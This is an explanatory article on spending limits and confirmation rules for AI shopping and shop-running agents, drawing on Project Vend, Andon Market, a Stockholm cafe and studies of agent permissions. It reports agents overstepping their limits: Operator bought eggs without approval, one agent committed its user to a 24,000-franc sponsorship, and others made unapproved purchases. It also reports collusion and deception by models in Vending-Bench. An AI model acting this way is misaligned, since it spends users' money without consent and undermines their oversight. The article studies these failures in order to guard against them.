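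These are not small errors. For demand between zero and 300, the expected profit from an order of Q units is proportional to:

Q ÷ 4 − Q² ÷ 600

This peaks at 75 units and becomes negative above 150. The human participants' average order would still make a small profit, but GPT-4o's would lose money.

The models can also order too little. GPT-4o ordered 176 units of a high-profit product when the best order was 225. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found the same pattern in six models, which all ordered too much of the low-profit product and too little of the high-profit one. GPT-4o mini ordered 117 units when the best order was 225 and 110 when it was 75. Like Gemini 3 Flash in the inventory tests, it had information about the cost of surplus stock but hardly used it. For these older models, calculating the target with a formula seems safer than describing the penalties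 and leaving the model to balance them.

### Extreme effort for a modest goal

An agent that pursues its target faithfully might still go to extremes to make sure of reaching it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it always has a reason to gather more resources and check again.

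A one-sided target has a simpler version of this problem. Suppose the goal is to have at least 300 cases by Friday, and each supplier has an independent 5% chance of failing to deliver. One order for 300 cases succeeds 95% of the time. Ordering another 300 from a second supplier raises the chance to 99.75%, and a third order raises it to about 99.99%. An agent that maximises this probability will keep placing duplicate orders as long as it can find suppliers. A penalty for ending above the band removes the reason to place duplicate orders, but the agent still has a reason to keep checking endlessly.

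Satisficing doesn't fully answer the objection. An agent that needs to be only 99% sure may stop there, but nothing in its goal requires it to stop. MIRI notes that a satisficing agent might build a maximiser, since maximising is a very effective way to pass a threshold. A quantilizer is less likely to build one, as long as doing so would be very unlikely under its trusted distribution.

A more direct reply is to charge the agent for effort. Suppose reaching the band is worth $1,000, the stock count has a 10% chance of being wrong, and each recount catches 90% of the remaining errors. The first recount is worth $90, the second $9 and the third 90 cents. If a recount costs $20, the agent does one and stops. If reaching the band were worth a thousand times as much, $1 million, the agent would still do only four.

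This depends on counting every kind of effort against the agent. If the shop counts staff time but not messages to suppliers, the agent may replace recounts with hundreds of emails asking for confirmation. The owner would then be repeating the mistake of leaving cost out of the revenue goal. The agent would also have reason to keep recounting for longer if each recount caught far fewer than 90% of the remaining errors.

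A deadline also helps. If the goal is to have between 300 and 330 cases at closing time on Friday, nothing the agent does on Saturday can affect the result. But an agent told to get the goods "as soon as possible" could deliver them quickly and then spend years confirming that they had arrived.

An agent can still do damage before its deadline, and Knight Capital's router did its damage in under an hour. A shop also needs lemonade next week, so its goal will usually repeat. Repetition may discourage drastic action, because angering suppliers or staff this week could make next week's target harder to reach. But it also gives the agent a reason to secure future supplies, perhaps by signing a long contract the owner would never have approved. Whether a repeating goal is safer depends on how the agent weighs those possibilities.

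*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* favours limiting how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning. Developers do not adjust the agent based on outcomes after a set time, so it has less incentive to develop elaborate long-term schemes. But if a purchasing agent's training covers only one week and goods take two weeks to arrive, the surplus from an excessive order will not affect its training. Someone who understands the later costs would have to judge the agent's orders when it places them.

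Current agents sometimes check or search for too long, though apparently not because they have calculated that one more check is worthwhile. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that keep searching after finding the key information, and verification agents that reject results that already meet the goal. It attributes this to a temporary subgoal displacing the main task. A hard limit of three recounts would stop an agent without the owner needing to know why it was still counting.

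## Shops run by AI agents: Project Vend, Andon Market and a Stockholm café

Since 2025, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that evaluates AI systems for safety, have let language models run small shops with real money. Most of the agents' odd orders were small enough to pass any ordinary limit, and none was on the scale of Citigroup's. One agent bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and another filled a boutique with candles.

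### What each agent controlled

Project Vend began in early 2025 with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad checkout in Anthropic's San Francisco office. An agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on the messaging service Slack. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the first of two reports on the experiment, its task was to make a profit from popular products, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The shop held about 30 of each product, and the instructions told Claudius not to "make orders excessively larger than this." This was at best a soft limit, because nothing blocked a larger order, "excessively" was undefined, and the instruction limited only quantity, so an order for 30 solid metal cubes would comply.

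Claudius could not pay for anything itself. Its emails to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, whose staff posed as the wholesalers without telling Claudius. So a person handled every purchase, but mainly to fill the order rather than to check it.

The agents had more freedom in the later shops. In 2026 Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop at $7,500 a month. It gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, $100,000 and the goal of turning a profit. In its launch post, quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*, the company invited the AI "to do whatever it wanted" with the space. Luna decided the stock, prices, opening hours and supplier contracts, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April. A café in Stockholm opened the same month under Mona, an agent that ran on Google's Gemini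 and had a budget of about $21,000, according to Futurism.

It is less clear which decisions people could veto. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written by the AI agent Luna, describes how Luna ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards without prior human approval. Luna consulted a human "Board" when a tool broke or the strategy was uncertain. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from the news site SFGate, who wrote five months later that people still had to rubber-stamp any decision Luna made. Neither account is strong evidence, because the first is a language model's description of its own work and the second is an aside in a scathing review.

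Andon Labs controlled employment more tightly. It is the legal employer of Luna's two full-time workers, according to Fortune (2026). It also intervened several times when Luna did not follow labour law, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026).

### Which limits would have caught the orders

| Purchase | What went wrong | Quantity cap | Budget | Confirmation step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
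| 120 eggs | The café had no stove | No | No | Yes, if a barista is asked |
| 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes | The sandwiches needed fresh ones | Unlikely | No | Yes, if a barista is asked |
| 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves | Orders had no link to use | Only if based on weeks of use | No | Perhaps |
| Ten orders to one supplier in 48 hours | The agent lost track of earlier orders | No | No | Only if it lists recent orders |
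| Many kinds of candle | Vague goal, no link to sales | Only for candles as a group | Only for candles as a group | Perhaps |
| Metal cubes sold at a loss | Claudius agreed to requests without checking the cost | No | Only limits the total loss | Only if it shows both prices |
| Onion price contract | The contract was illegal | No | No | Yes, if someone knows the law |
| Three-year electricity contract | The agent did not look for the cheapest supplier | No | Only if it counts all three years | Yes, if it shows alternatives |

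Mona ordered the eggs and tomatoes because it lacked facts about the café. When the baristas told Mona that they could not cook the eggs, it suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona bought tinned tomatoes for the sandwiches because fresh ones were spoiling too fast, according to the Andon Labs post quoted by Willison (2026). Euronews (2026) reported that one barista put the tomatoes at 15 kg. A cap is unlikely to catch either amount, since another café might use 120 eggs in a few days.

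A better check would compare each ingredient with a list of the dishes the kitchen can make. It would block an order for one egg as well as an order for 120. A barista could make the same check from memory, but a manager in another country might approve the eggs, just as someone in Orkney approved the wrong wheelie bins.

### Orders with no link to sales

Mona also bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 gloves and four first-aid kits. Futurism reports that Andon Labs suspected the cause was the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. When an old order dropped out of that window, Mona no longer had a record of the purchase. As in the lemonade shop, a count was missing, and ordinary software can keep it for the agent.

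At two napkins a sale and ten sales a day, 6,000 napkins last 300 days. A cap of eight weeks' use would have blocked the order, but a café in its first week has no sales record to base the cap on. The owner has to guess, and guessing too high does little harm with goods that don't spoil.

Mona wasted some money by ordering too often. It placed ten orders with one supplier of disposable goods in 48 hours and spent $106 on delivery fees, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). A limit of one order per supplier per day would have caught the second order. Mona also missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to pay for emergency deliveries. One arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in for it on a day off. Upper limits don't prevent missed deadlines, but a fixed daily time for ordering bread might.

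Mona's ordering mistakes also affected suppliers, who often received several emails headed "EMERGENCY" asking them to change or cancel an order. Willison objects that these people never agreed to take part in an experiment, and argues that a human should approve any outgoing action that affects others. A spending cap would not help suppliers, because it limits only what the owner spends.

Luna's candles are harder to classify. Bloomberg's headline is *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, but bzh.life's Ukrainian summary of the story, *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, specifies that Luna ordered too many kinds of scented candle. *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times report in The Star, describes candles of every shape, size and smell beside two boxes of an imitation Connect Four and four copies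 of a book about mushrooms. If Luna bought a few of each kind of candle, a cap on each product would allow all of them. The shop would need a cap on candles as a group, or a rule that releases money for more candles only as the existing ones sell.

The goal of turning a profit allowed this because it did not specify what kind of shop to run, and Luna had no earlier sales to work from. In August, Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026) still described candles as the most common item in the shop, though customer demand was not the reason.

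### Requests and contracts

An Anthropic employee asked Claudius, as a joke, to stock a cube of tungsten, an unusually heavy metal, and colleagues then ordered their own. Claudius quoted prices without researching what the cubes cost, then bought a lot of them to sell for less than it had paid. The purchase caused the steepest fall in the shop's value during the first phase.

Some of the demand for cubes at those prices was real, but customers had every reason to accept prices that were too low and refuse those that were too high, much as owners accepted Zillow's most generous offers. Claudius also missed a profitable sale. When someone offered it $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish drink that sells online for $15, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

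People at Andon Labs handled the buying, so the order for the cubes went through a human before the shop paid for them. An approver who sees only the supplier's price can't tell that the agent has promised the goods to a customer for less. Andon Labs may also have noticed the lower price and let the purchase through, since it wanted to see what Claudius would do.

An employee later suggested a contract to fix the price of onions for January, and the agents proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. If the market price rose, the shop would pay the difference. At $2 a pound it would owe $540, and the loss had no upper limit, so checking the $260 total would not have shown how much the shop could lose. The contract would also have broken a 1958 US law that bans trading in onion futures. The agents dropped the plan after another employee told them about the law.

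Mona signed a three-year, fixed-price electricity contract with the Swedish company Vattenfall without looking for the cheapest supplier. Many companies had asked for BankID, the digital identity Swedes use to sign agreements, which an AI can't have. Vedomosti reports that Vattenfall did not ask for it. Under a monthly budget, only a modest first bill would be counted. To catch a commitment like this, a spending limit has to apply to the cost of the whole term when the agent signs.

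### What Anthropic changed

By December 2025 Claudius was running two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London, and weekly losses had largely stopped. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes several changes. Claudius ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and its inventory system now always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also compare suppliers using a web browser and send customers a payment link before ordering their goods. It still could not pay suppliers, a limit meant to make it check with a person before every purchase.

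Anthropic also required Claudius to research a product's price and delivery time before answering a request for it. Prices went up and waits grew longer, but the quotes were more realistic, and Anthropic counts this among the most effective changes. The payment link prevents unsold stock, but it doesn't stop the shop from selling below cost. If a cube costs $80 and a customer pays $60 in advance, the shop still loses $20, so it needs to know the cost before it quotes a price.

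The supervising agent helped much less. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set targets and decided on financial requests. Cash was another copy of the same model. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which cost the shop the whole sale. It refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Many of those requests may have been reasonable, but Anthropic suspects the shop became profitable despite its chief executive.

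Neither agent identified a problem with the onion contract. Anthropic attributes their shared blind spots to running on the same model, which fits the Beer Game finding that asking a model the same question 100 times did not make its orders steadier. Cash was also unreliable at arithmetic. In one message, it set a revenue target of $15,000, reported $2,649.20 so far and gave the gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. A spreadsheet would keep the running total more reliably.

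Anthropic made many changes at once, so the results don't show how much each one contributed. Customer behavior also changed, as employees grew tired of pressing Claudius for discounts. When Anthropic then gave Wall Street Journal reporters access to the agent, they talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot. A confirmation step on purchases doesn't prevent such losses, because they happen after the shop has bought the goods.

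### A simulated year of trading

Andon Labs had built a simulation of this business, Vending-Bench, before it installed the fridge. In it, a language model runs a vending-machine company for a simulated year, which takes tens of thousands of steps. In late 2024 every model struggled to avoid getting stuck in loops. The best model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, tried to report a "financial cybercrime" to the FBI after concluding that someone had hacked its bank account.

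Claude Opus 4 passed the human baseline in May 2025. In September 2026, Andon Labs wrote that new models had kept raising the best score without reaching a plateau, according to the French translation of the company's post in *Andon Labs lance Pion*.

Vending-Bench has no maximum score, so it rewards a model for making as much money as possible and never for stopping at a target. Andon Labs found collusion and deception from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards in a version where several agents compete. Anthropic changed its training for Opus 4.8, which greatly reduced the deception, but some of the newest models still collude. A quantity cap would not prevent two agents from fixing a price. Vending-Bench measures whether an agent can keep trading competently for a year, which is useful to an owner, but a high score does not justify removing the limits on the agent.

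It also leaves out much of what went wrong in the real shops, such as a kitchen without a stove. Andon Labs moved to real businesses because it found simulations gave an incomplete picture. The company says the best models could run the office vending machine at a profit by late 2025, while the shop and café lost money at first because of rent and wages.

### Why the shops still lose money

etailment reports that after five months, Andon Market had a little over $60,000 of its $100,000 left. The shop had taken in about $20,000, or roughly $130 a day, while Luna had estimated that it needed $500 a day to break even. The AI alone had cost about $20,000.

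These figures imply that Luna spent about $60,000. Five months' rent ($37,500) and the AI bill ($20,000) account for $57,500 of that, leaving $2,500 for stock and two full-time employees. Andon Labs must therefore be paying some of the costs from outside Luna's budget, and the true loss is probably well above $40,000. Surplus candles are a minor part of the problem, because the shop's revenue would only have covered the AI bill even if Luna had never bought any.

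A human manager might also have lost money there, but Andon Labs did not give one the same lease and budget for comparison. It also has only one shop and one café. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, it plans to switch to better models as companies release them, so an improvement could come from the model or from more months of trading.

The published errors are also a selective sample. Andon Labs describes its work as giving AI agents real money and "documenting the consequences", Anthropic's employees set out to trick Claudius, and the baristas displayed Mona's strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. Nobody has published the number of sensible orders, so we can't calculate an error rate from these cases. Since September 2026, Andon Labs has also offered Pion, the software behind its shops, to other businesses, which gives it a reason to report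 successes.

### When the agent stops buying

By November 2026 the café had gone from ordering too much to ordering too little. Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model, but customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of those days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. A barista said that Mona had noticed unsold pastries going to waste in the summer and had stopped ordering fresh food altogether. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature, according to Kenh14's Vietnamese report, *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*.

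Eliminating waste is a bounded objective that an agent can fully meet by buying nothing. Suppose a bun costs $1.50 and sells for $4.50, and each of ten customers a day has a 40% chance of wanting one. The café makes the most profit on average by ordering five buns a day. It throws away about a quarter of them but still makes about $9.40 a day, compared with nothing if it orders no buns.

Mona's decision would have passed every upper limit in the table. A minimum order would have caught it, as would a rule that the agent must ask before dropping a whole category of goods. Sales records are unlikely to reveal the mistake, because they don't show how many customers wanted a pastry and couldn't buy one. The barista saw office workers and families walk out at lunchtime. The café had a telephone on the wall for giving Mona feedback, but callers only got a message about the opening hours.

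## Shopping agents: when to ask before buying

A personal shopping agent can usually reach its user by text message, so it can ask before it buys. Asking every time makes the user read every order, which is much of the work they wanted to avoid, but an agent that never asks will sometimes buy things the user would have refused. Most agents are meant to fall somewhere in between, asking for confirmation before purchases and other important actions.

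### Three commitments that nobody approved

In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered." Operator bought a dozen eggs through the delivery service Instacart for $31.43 (*I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life*, 2025). The eggs cost $13.19, more than twice the price Operator had already found elsewhere, and fees and a tip made up the rest. Fowler had logged Operator in to his grocery accounts so it could compare prices, which also gave it access to his saved credit cards. He learned of the purchase from a phone alert about the charge.

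In *Introducing Operator*, OpenAI promised that the agent would ask for approval before submitting an order. Operator's standing instructions, quoted in Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (2025), required it to get final confirmation before a purchase, but not before adding an item to a cart. But OpenAI relied largely on training the model to ask. In a test of 607 tasks, it asked an average of 92% of the time when it should have, according to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025). At that rate, an agent that makes one purchase a week would skip about four confirmations a year.

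Most skipped confirmations do no harm, because most purchases are right. Before adding safeguards to Operator, OpenAI gave its model 100 everyday requests and found 13 errors. Five were hard to reverse or potentially severe, including a wrong item in a food delivery. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that Operator's successor asked before every financial transaction in tests. However, OpenAI had warned in its earlier document on Operator that a perfect test score doesn't guarantee the same performance in real use.

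Operator also told Fowler that the order had cost $19.68, perhaps because the checkout screen hid some of the fees. A $20 spending limit based on that figure would have allowed the order.

An agent can also commit its user to a payment without using a checkout. In January 2026 Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small San Francisco start-up, asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated by text message with a businessman in Switzerland and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. This violated his original instructions, according to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a syndicated New York Times report. Heyneman couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 just to attend.

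Heyneman's instructions seem to have been the only limit on what the agent could promise. Andrew Lee, the founder of Tasklet, the tool Heyneman used, explains in CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* that conflicting instructions in a prompt can cause such problems. For example, "get me a slot" and "don't spend much" conflict if every slot is expensive, and the agent has to guess which matters more. Lee told the New York Times that a user might let an agent draft as many emails as it wants but make it check before sending one. With a similar rule for text messages, the agent would have had to check with Heyneman before promising the sponsorship.

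In October 2026, Mint carried a Wall Street Journal report on personal agents that described an unapproved purchase. Annica Benning had returned a swimsuit and asked her agent, made by the start-up Instinct, to suggest alternatives. It sent her a link to approve its choice, a bikini, then bought it without her approval. She couldn't cancel the order. Benning's explanation is that Instinct requires approval through a link for anything involving a credit card, and this purchase used store credit.

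If she is right, the rule should have depended on whether she stood to lose something, not on how she paid. The same agent booked her a table on a night when she had other plans, at a restaurant that charges $50 a head for no-shows. The booking cost nothing at first, so a rule about card payments would have missed it, just as a monthly budget would have missed most of the cost of Mona's electricity contract. A confirmation rule should cover anything that spends the user's money or credit, or obliges the user to pay later.

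### What sixteen models did with permission to buy

Fowler never gave Operator permission to buy anything. Many users will give an agent permission, which raises the question of when the agent should use it. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) compared what agents do with what people would allow.

They started from real shoppers whose reviews raised the same concern, such as poor fit, about more than one purchase. For each shopper they wrote a case in which everything favoured buying. The product matched the shopper's taste, the product information settled the concern, the shop accepted returns, the price was normal and there was no hurry. They then changed one detail at a time, or occasionally two. They built similar cases for hotel bookings.

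Sixteen models from four companies read the cases and either asked the user or chose an action ranging from recommending the product to buying it. The researchers also varied the user's standing instruction in five steps, from "buy only if certain" to "just buy the best match".

| Change to the favourable case | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Price anywhere from 12% to 90% of the user's stated ceiling | Bought 91–99% of the time under neutral and permissive instructions |
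| Price 20% above the ceiling | Bought 0.4% of the time |
| Product information missing or contradictory | Held back every time under the most cautious instruction, but about 60% of the time under the most permissive |
| Final sale (clothing) | Held back 92% of the time under the most cautious instruction and 17% under the most permissive |
| Poor match to the shopper's taste | Bought 89% of the time |
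| Weak product information plus a low-stock warning | Bought more often than without the warning, by 12 percentage points under the most permissive instruction |

The price results suggest that users can limit an agent's spending by setting a ceiling. Even models that bought every time below the ceiling almost never bought above it. But unless the instruction was cautious, they bought no less often just below the ceiling than at a low price, so a user who sets a $500 ceiling for shoes has in effect approved a pair at $450. The models were also told clearly how each price compared with the ceiling. An agent that misreads the total, as Operator did, could exceed the ceiling while appearing to respect it.

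Each model had to report whether the product information settled the shopper's concern. In 60% of the purchases made on weak evidence, the model bought the product after reporting that the information was missing or contradictory, so misreading does not explain these purchases.

The researchers asked 15 annotators to judge 270 cases as if they were the shopper. For each case, the annotators chose the most they would let the agent do on its own: don't buy, confirm first or buy automatically. One annotator judged every case and the others judged 60 each, so each case had four or five answers. Even when everything favoured the purchase, annotators rejected automatic buying in 37 of 63 answers, nearly always choosing "confirm first" instead.

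When the researchers delegated the purchase to the models, the models bought in 39% to 87% of the cases where an annotator had withheld permission. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this least often, and Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-Next-80B did it most often. On average, the models asked for confirmation in 4% of cases, while the annotators wanted it in half.

The prompt in this test pushed the models to buy by stating that the user did not want to hear from them unless truly necessary, and that stopping at a recommendation would leave the task unfinished. Some pressure was needed, because a model asked for suggestions will only make suggestions. Still, the 39–87% range describes agents instructed to finish the task. The most cautious instruction eliminated purchases on weak evidence, but it also kept the models from making many purchases that people would have allowed.

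### A second model that checks the evidence

Shimizu and colleagues then placed a separate, cheaper model between the agent and the purchase. It checked whether the product information settled the shopper's main concern. If not, the agent had to ask the user. This stopped every purchase on weak evidence, across all sixteen models and five instructions. Under the most permissive instruction, the checker triggered 181 confirmations, compared with 657 if every purchase had been confirmed.

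The checker belonged to the same class as GPT-5 mini, which was among the worst at holding back from a purchase when it was the shopper. The checker probably did better because its question was narrower. A model that only has to decide whether the reviews show that a shoe is wide enough has no task to finish and no user to avoid disturbing. Claudius's chief executive, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its goal of running a profitable shop, helped much less.

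The checker's perfect record probably overstates how well it would work in a real shop. The researchers created the weak cases by removing or contradicting the information about one feature, so the gaps were easy to find. They also tested the checker on recorded decisions rather than live purchases. And it checks only the evidence, so it would allow a final-sale jacket in a style the shopper dislikes as long as the reviews confirmed that it fitted.

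### People draw the line in different places

The annotators often disagreed, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed most about whether the purchase was reversible and least about price and taste. An "unauthorised" purchase in this study is therefore one that a particular annotator would not have allowed, though another might have.

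Some of this disagreement reflects consistent differences between people. A simple statistical model trained on 30 to 40 of one person's answers predicted whether that person would allow an automatic purchase. Its accuracy on new cases was 79% for the median annotator and ranged from 61% to 93% across annotators. It was also more accurate than the best choice of shopping model and standing instruction for each person, at 80% versus 64% for hotels and 81% versus 74% for clothing.

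The predictions did not carry over from one kind of purchase to another. For the annotator who judged all 270 cases, a model trained on either clothing or hotels scored 31–32% when tested on the other, about the same as guessing among the three answers. Someone who is comfortable letting an agent book hotels may still want to approve every clothing purchase.

The researchers also turned each annotator's answers into a short list of rules and added it to the prompt. Unauthorised purchases fell for every model, to between 11% and 48%, but the models missed 36% of the purchases the annotator would have allowed, up from 15%. The rules came from the same cases used in the test, so the results show that models partly follow such rules, but not how well the rules would suit new purchases.

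The study has other limitations. The annotators came from the researchers' own professional and academic network, and two of them co-wrote the paper, although excluding those two did not change the main results. The annotators applied their own standards, but to shopper profiles the researchers supplied and with no real money at stake. No annotator judged the same case twice, so some of the disagreement may come from individual inconsistency. None of the sixteen models came from Anthropic.

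### Rules that users write themselves

Users could also write the rules themselves, but this may protect them less than approving each action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 American adults who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of emails, an airport trip and follow-up tasks. The agent attempted 11 actions that were necessary for the tasks and seven that went beyond them, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages.

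The first group approved or denied every action. For the second, a model let some actions through and users decided on the rest. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside those categories went ahead automatically.

| | Approve every action | Model decides when to ask | User's own rules |
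|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Approved the insurance when asked | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Approved the lounge pass when asked | 32% | 39% | 61% |

In Yan's adjusted comparison, people with their own rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with a model filter, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

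The participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This postponed the decision, and they usually said yes when asked. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133. The other 15 went through automatically under "allow" rules.

"Ask" was a reasonable choice given the options. "Never spend money" would have blocked the requested ride to the airport, while "allow" would have let the agent buy the lounge pass as well. A narrower rule, such as allowing up to $60 for a ride to the airport and nothing else, would have permitted the ride and blocked the pass without a question to the user. Yan suggests that an agent could notice a pattern in a user's approvals and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm.

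It's debatable how many of the 133 approvals were mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the tasks did not call for it, and a traveller who forgot to ask for insurance may be glad of the offer. However, participants also approved 24 of the 56 requests for overreaching actions that they themselves had said, before the simulation, the agent should never take.

It is unclear from the experiment why people with their own rules approved more. They saw fewer requests than those who approved everything, so fatigue is not an obvious explanation. They may have assumed that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous actions. All three groups reported feeling similarly in control, so an owner can't judge a permission system by how safe it feels.

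The simulation also involved no real money and took about 11 minutes. Yan recruited some participants only for the group with rules, which weakened the random assignment. But among participants who joined before this recruitment, the gap between that group and the group that approved everything was even larger, at 25 points.

The system also has to recognise which actions a rule covers. Yan built software that uses a language model to sort an agent's tools into categories. In a test of "never" rules, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. If Benning's explanation is correct, Instinct's approval link had the same kind of gap.

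### How many questions are too many?

Approval fatigue might make matters worse for someone who uses an agent all day. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous request at first. After a certain number of reviews, the reviewer tires, and the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. The requests were 125 actions by a coding agent, some harmless and some destructive, and software scored how risky each one looked.

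| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Best share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The reviewer does better with fewer requests, even though some dangerous actions then go ahead without review. Turan acknowledges that this follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. No real people reviewed anything, and approving groceries is easier than judging computer commands, so the percentages are not estimates for shopping.

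Real reviewers also make mistakes before they tire. Yan's participants saw at most 18 requests each, fewer than the 25 that Turan's reviewer could handle before tiring, yet those who had to approve each action still let through 40% of the overreach. Fatigue would add to these errors. The Citigroup trader overrode a list of 711 warnings with one click.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether the user notices them. A shopping agent could occasionally propose an order in the wrong size, then cancel it if the user approves. A user who approves several of these orders is no longer reading the requests, so asking more often is unlikely to help. Checking the planted orders also takes attention, so they would have to be rare.

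### When a question is worth asking

An agent should ask when the expected loss from a wrong purchase exceeds the cost of interrupting the user. Let p be the probability that the purchase is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of an interruption. If the user always catches a wrong purchase, then asking costs c and not asking costs p × L on average. The agent should therefore ask when:

p × L > c

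In Yan's study, people with their own rules took about 9 seconds to answer each request. At $30 an hour, that time costs about 8 cents. A request also breaks the user's concentration and may delay the order, so suppose the full cost is 50 cents.

Suppose a shopping agent could wrongly buy either a $15 item that the user can return or a $900 item on final sale. Return shipping costs about $8 in Shimizu and colleagues' clothing cases. If the user also spends ten minutes packing and posting the parcel, and that time is worth $5, the $15 mistake costs about $13. The $900 mistake costs the full $900, assuming the user can neither use nor resell the item.

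The chance of an error depends on the purchase. A repeat order of a familiar product might be wrong one time in 50, but the rate may be much higher for unfamiliar products. In November 2026 Visa reported that 22 models had failed 42.8% of its simulated shopping tests. In 54% of those failures, or about 23% of all runs, the model still made a purchase. Some of those purchases may have suited the customer, because a model also failed if it bought without finding out enough about the customer's needs.

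| Purchase | Loss if wrong | Expected loss at a 2% error rate | Expected loss at a 23% error rate | Ask if the error rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15, returnable | $13 | $0.26: buy | $2.99: ask | 3.8% |
| $900, final sale | $900 | $18: ask | $207: ask | 0.06% |

The agent can reorder a familiar $15 item without asking, but should ask about an unfamiliar one even though the user can return it. It should ask about the $900 item either way, unless it makes fewer than one error in 1,800 purchases. For Heyneman's sponsorship, the limit would be about one error in 62,000. Shopping agents make errors far more often than that. The best model in Visa's tests failed 17.8% of its attempts, and in *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), the best of eight agents filled the cart exactly right in 57% of trials.

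A user can turn the rule into a price ceiling. At a 2% error rate and 50 cents per interruption, the agent should ask before any final-sale purchase above $25. An explicit ceiling may work better than telling the agent to be careful with final sales. In Shimizu and colleagues' study, models almost always respected a stated ceiling but, under permissive instructions, mostly ignored whether an item could be returned.

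Asking better questions earlier can reduce the error rate. The five models that uncovered the most hidden needs in Visa's tests passed 70% of the time, compared with 44% for the five that uncovered the fewest. Asking sooner may not help on its own, however. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 asked the user a question in every task, usually near the start, while models such as Claude Opus asked in only 10–20% of tasks, and asked late. The models that asked early did no better on requirements the user had left unstated.

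### Adjusting the rule

The calculation so far assumes that the user catches every wrong purchase. If the user catches only a fraction d of them, the agent should ask when d × p × L > c. Suppose d is 60%, the share of overreach that Yan's participants blocked when they approved every action. The error rate above which the agent should ask about the $15 item then rises from 3.8% to 6.4%. The agent should still ask about the $900 item, but at a 23% error rate the user's expected loss is about $83 even after it asks. If the shop sold a returnable version and a return cost $50, that loss would fall to less than $5. The returnable version would be worth buying even if it cost $75 more.

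Fatigue raises the cost of each question. In Turan's simulation, one needless question to a tired reviewer reduces the chance of catching the next error by 2 percentage points. If the next request is for an unfamiliar $900 item, that reduction adds about $4 to the expected loss, eight times the assumed cost of the interruption. An agent with many questions should ask about the largest expected losses first and may do better to skip the smallest.

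The rule also applies to each purchase separately, so the agent could place sixty familiar $15 orders without asking, although together they cost $900. If the errors are independent, the expected loss is only about $16. But an agent that has lost track of its earlier orders, as Mona may have done, could be wrong nearly every time, and the loss would approach $780. The agent should count everything it has bought since the user last approved something, or also have a cumulative limit.

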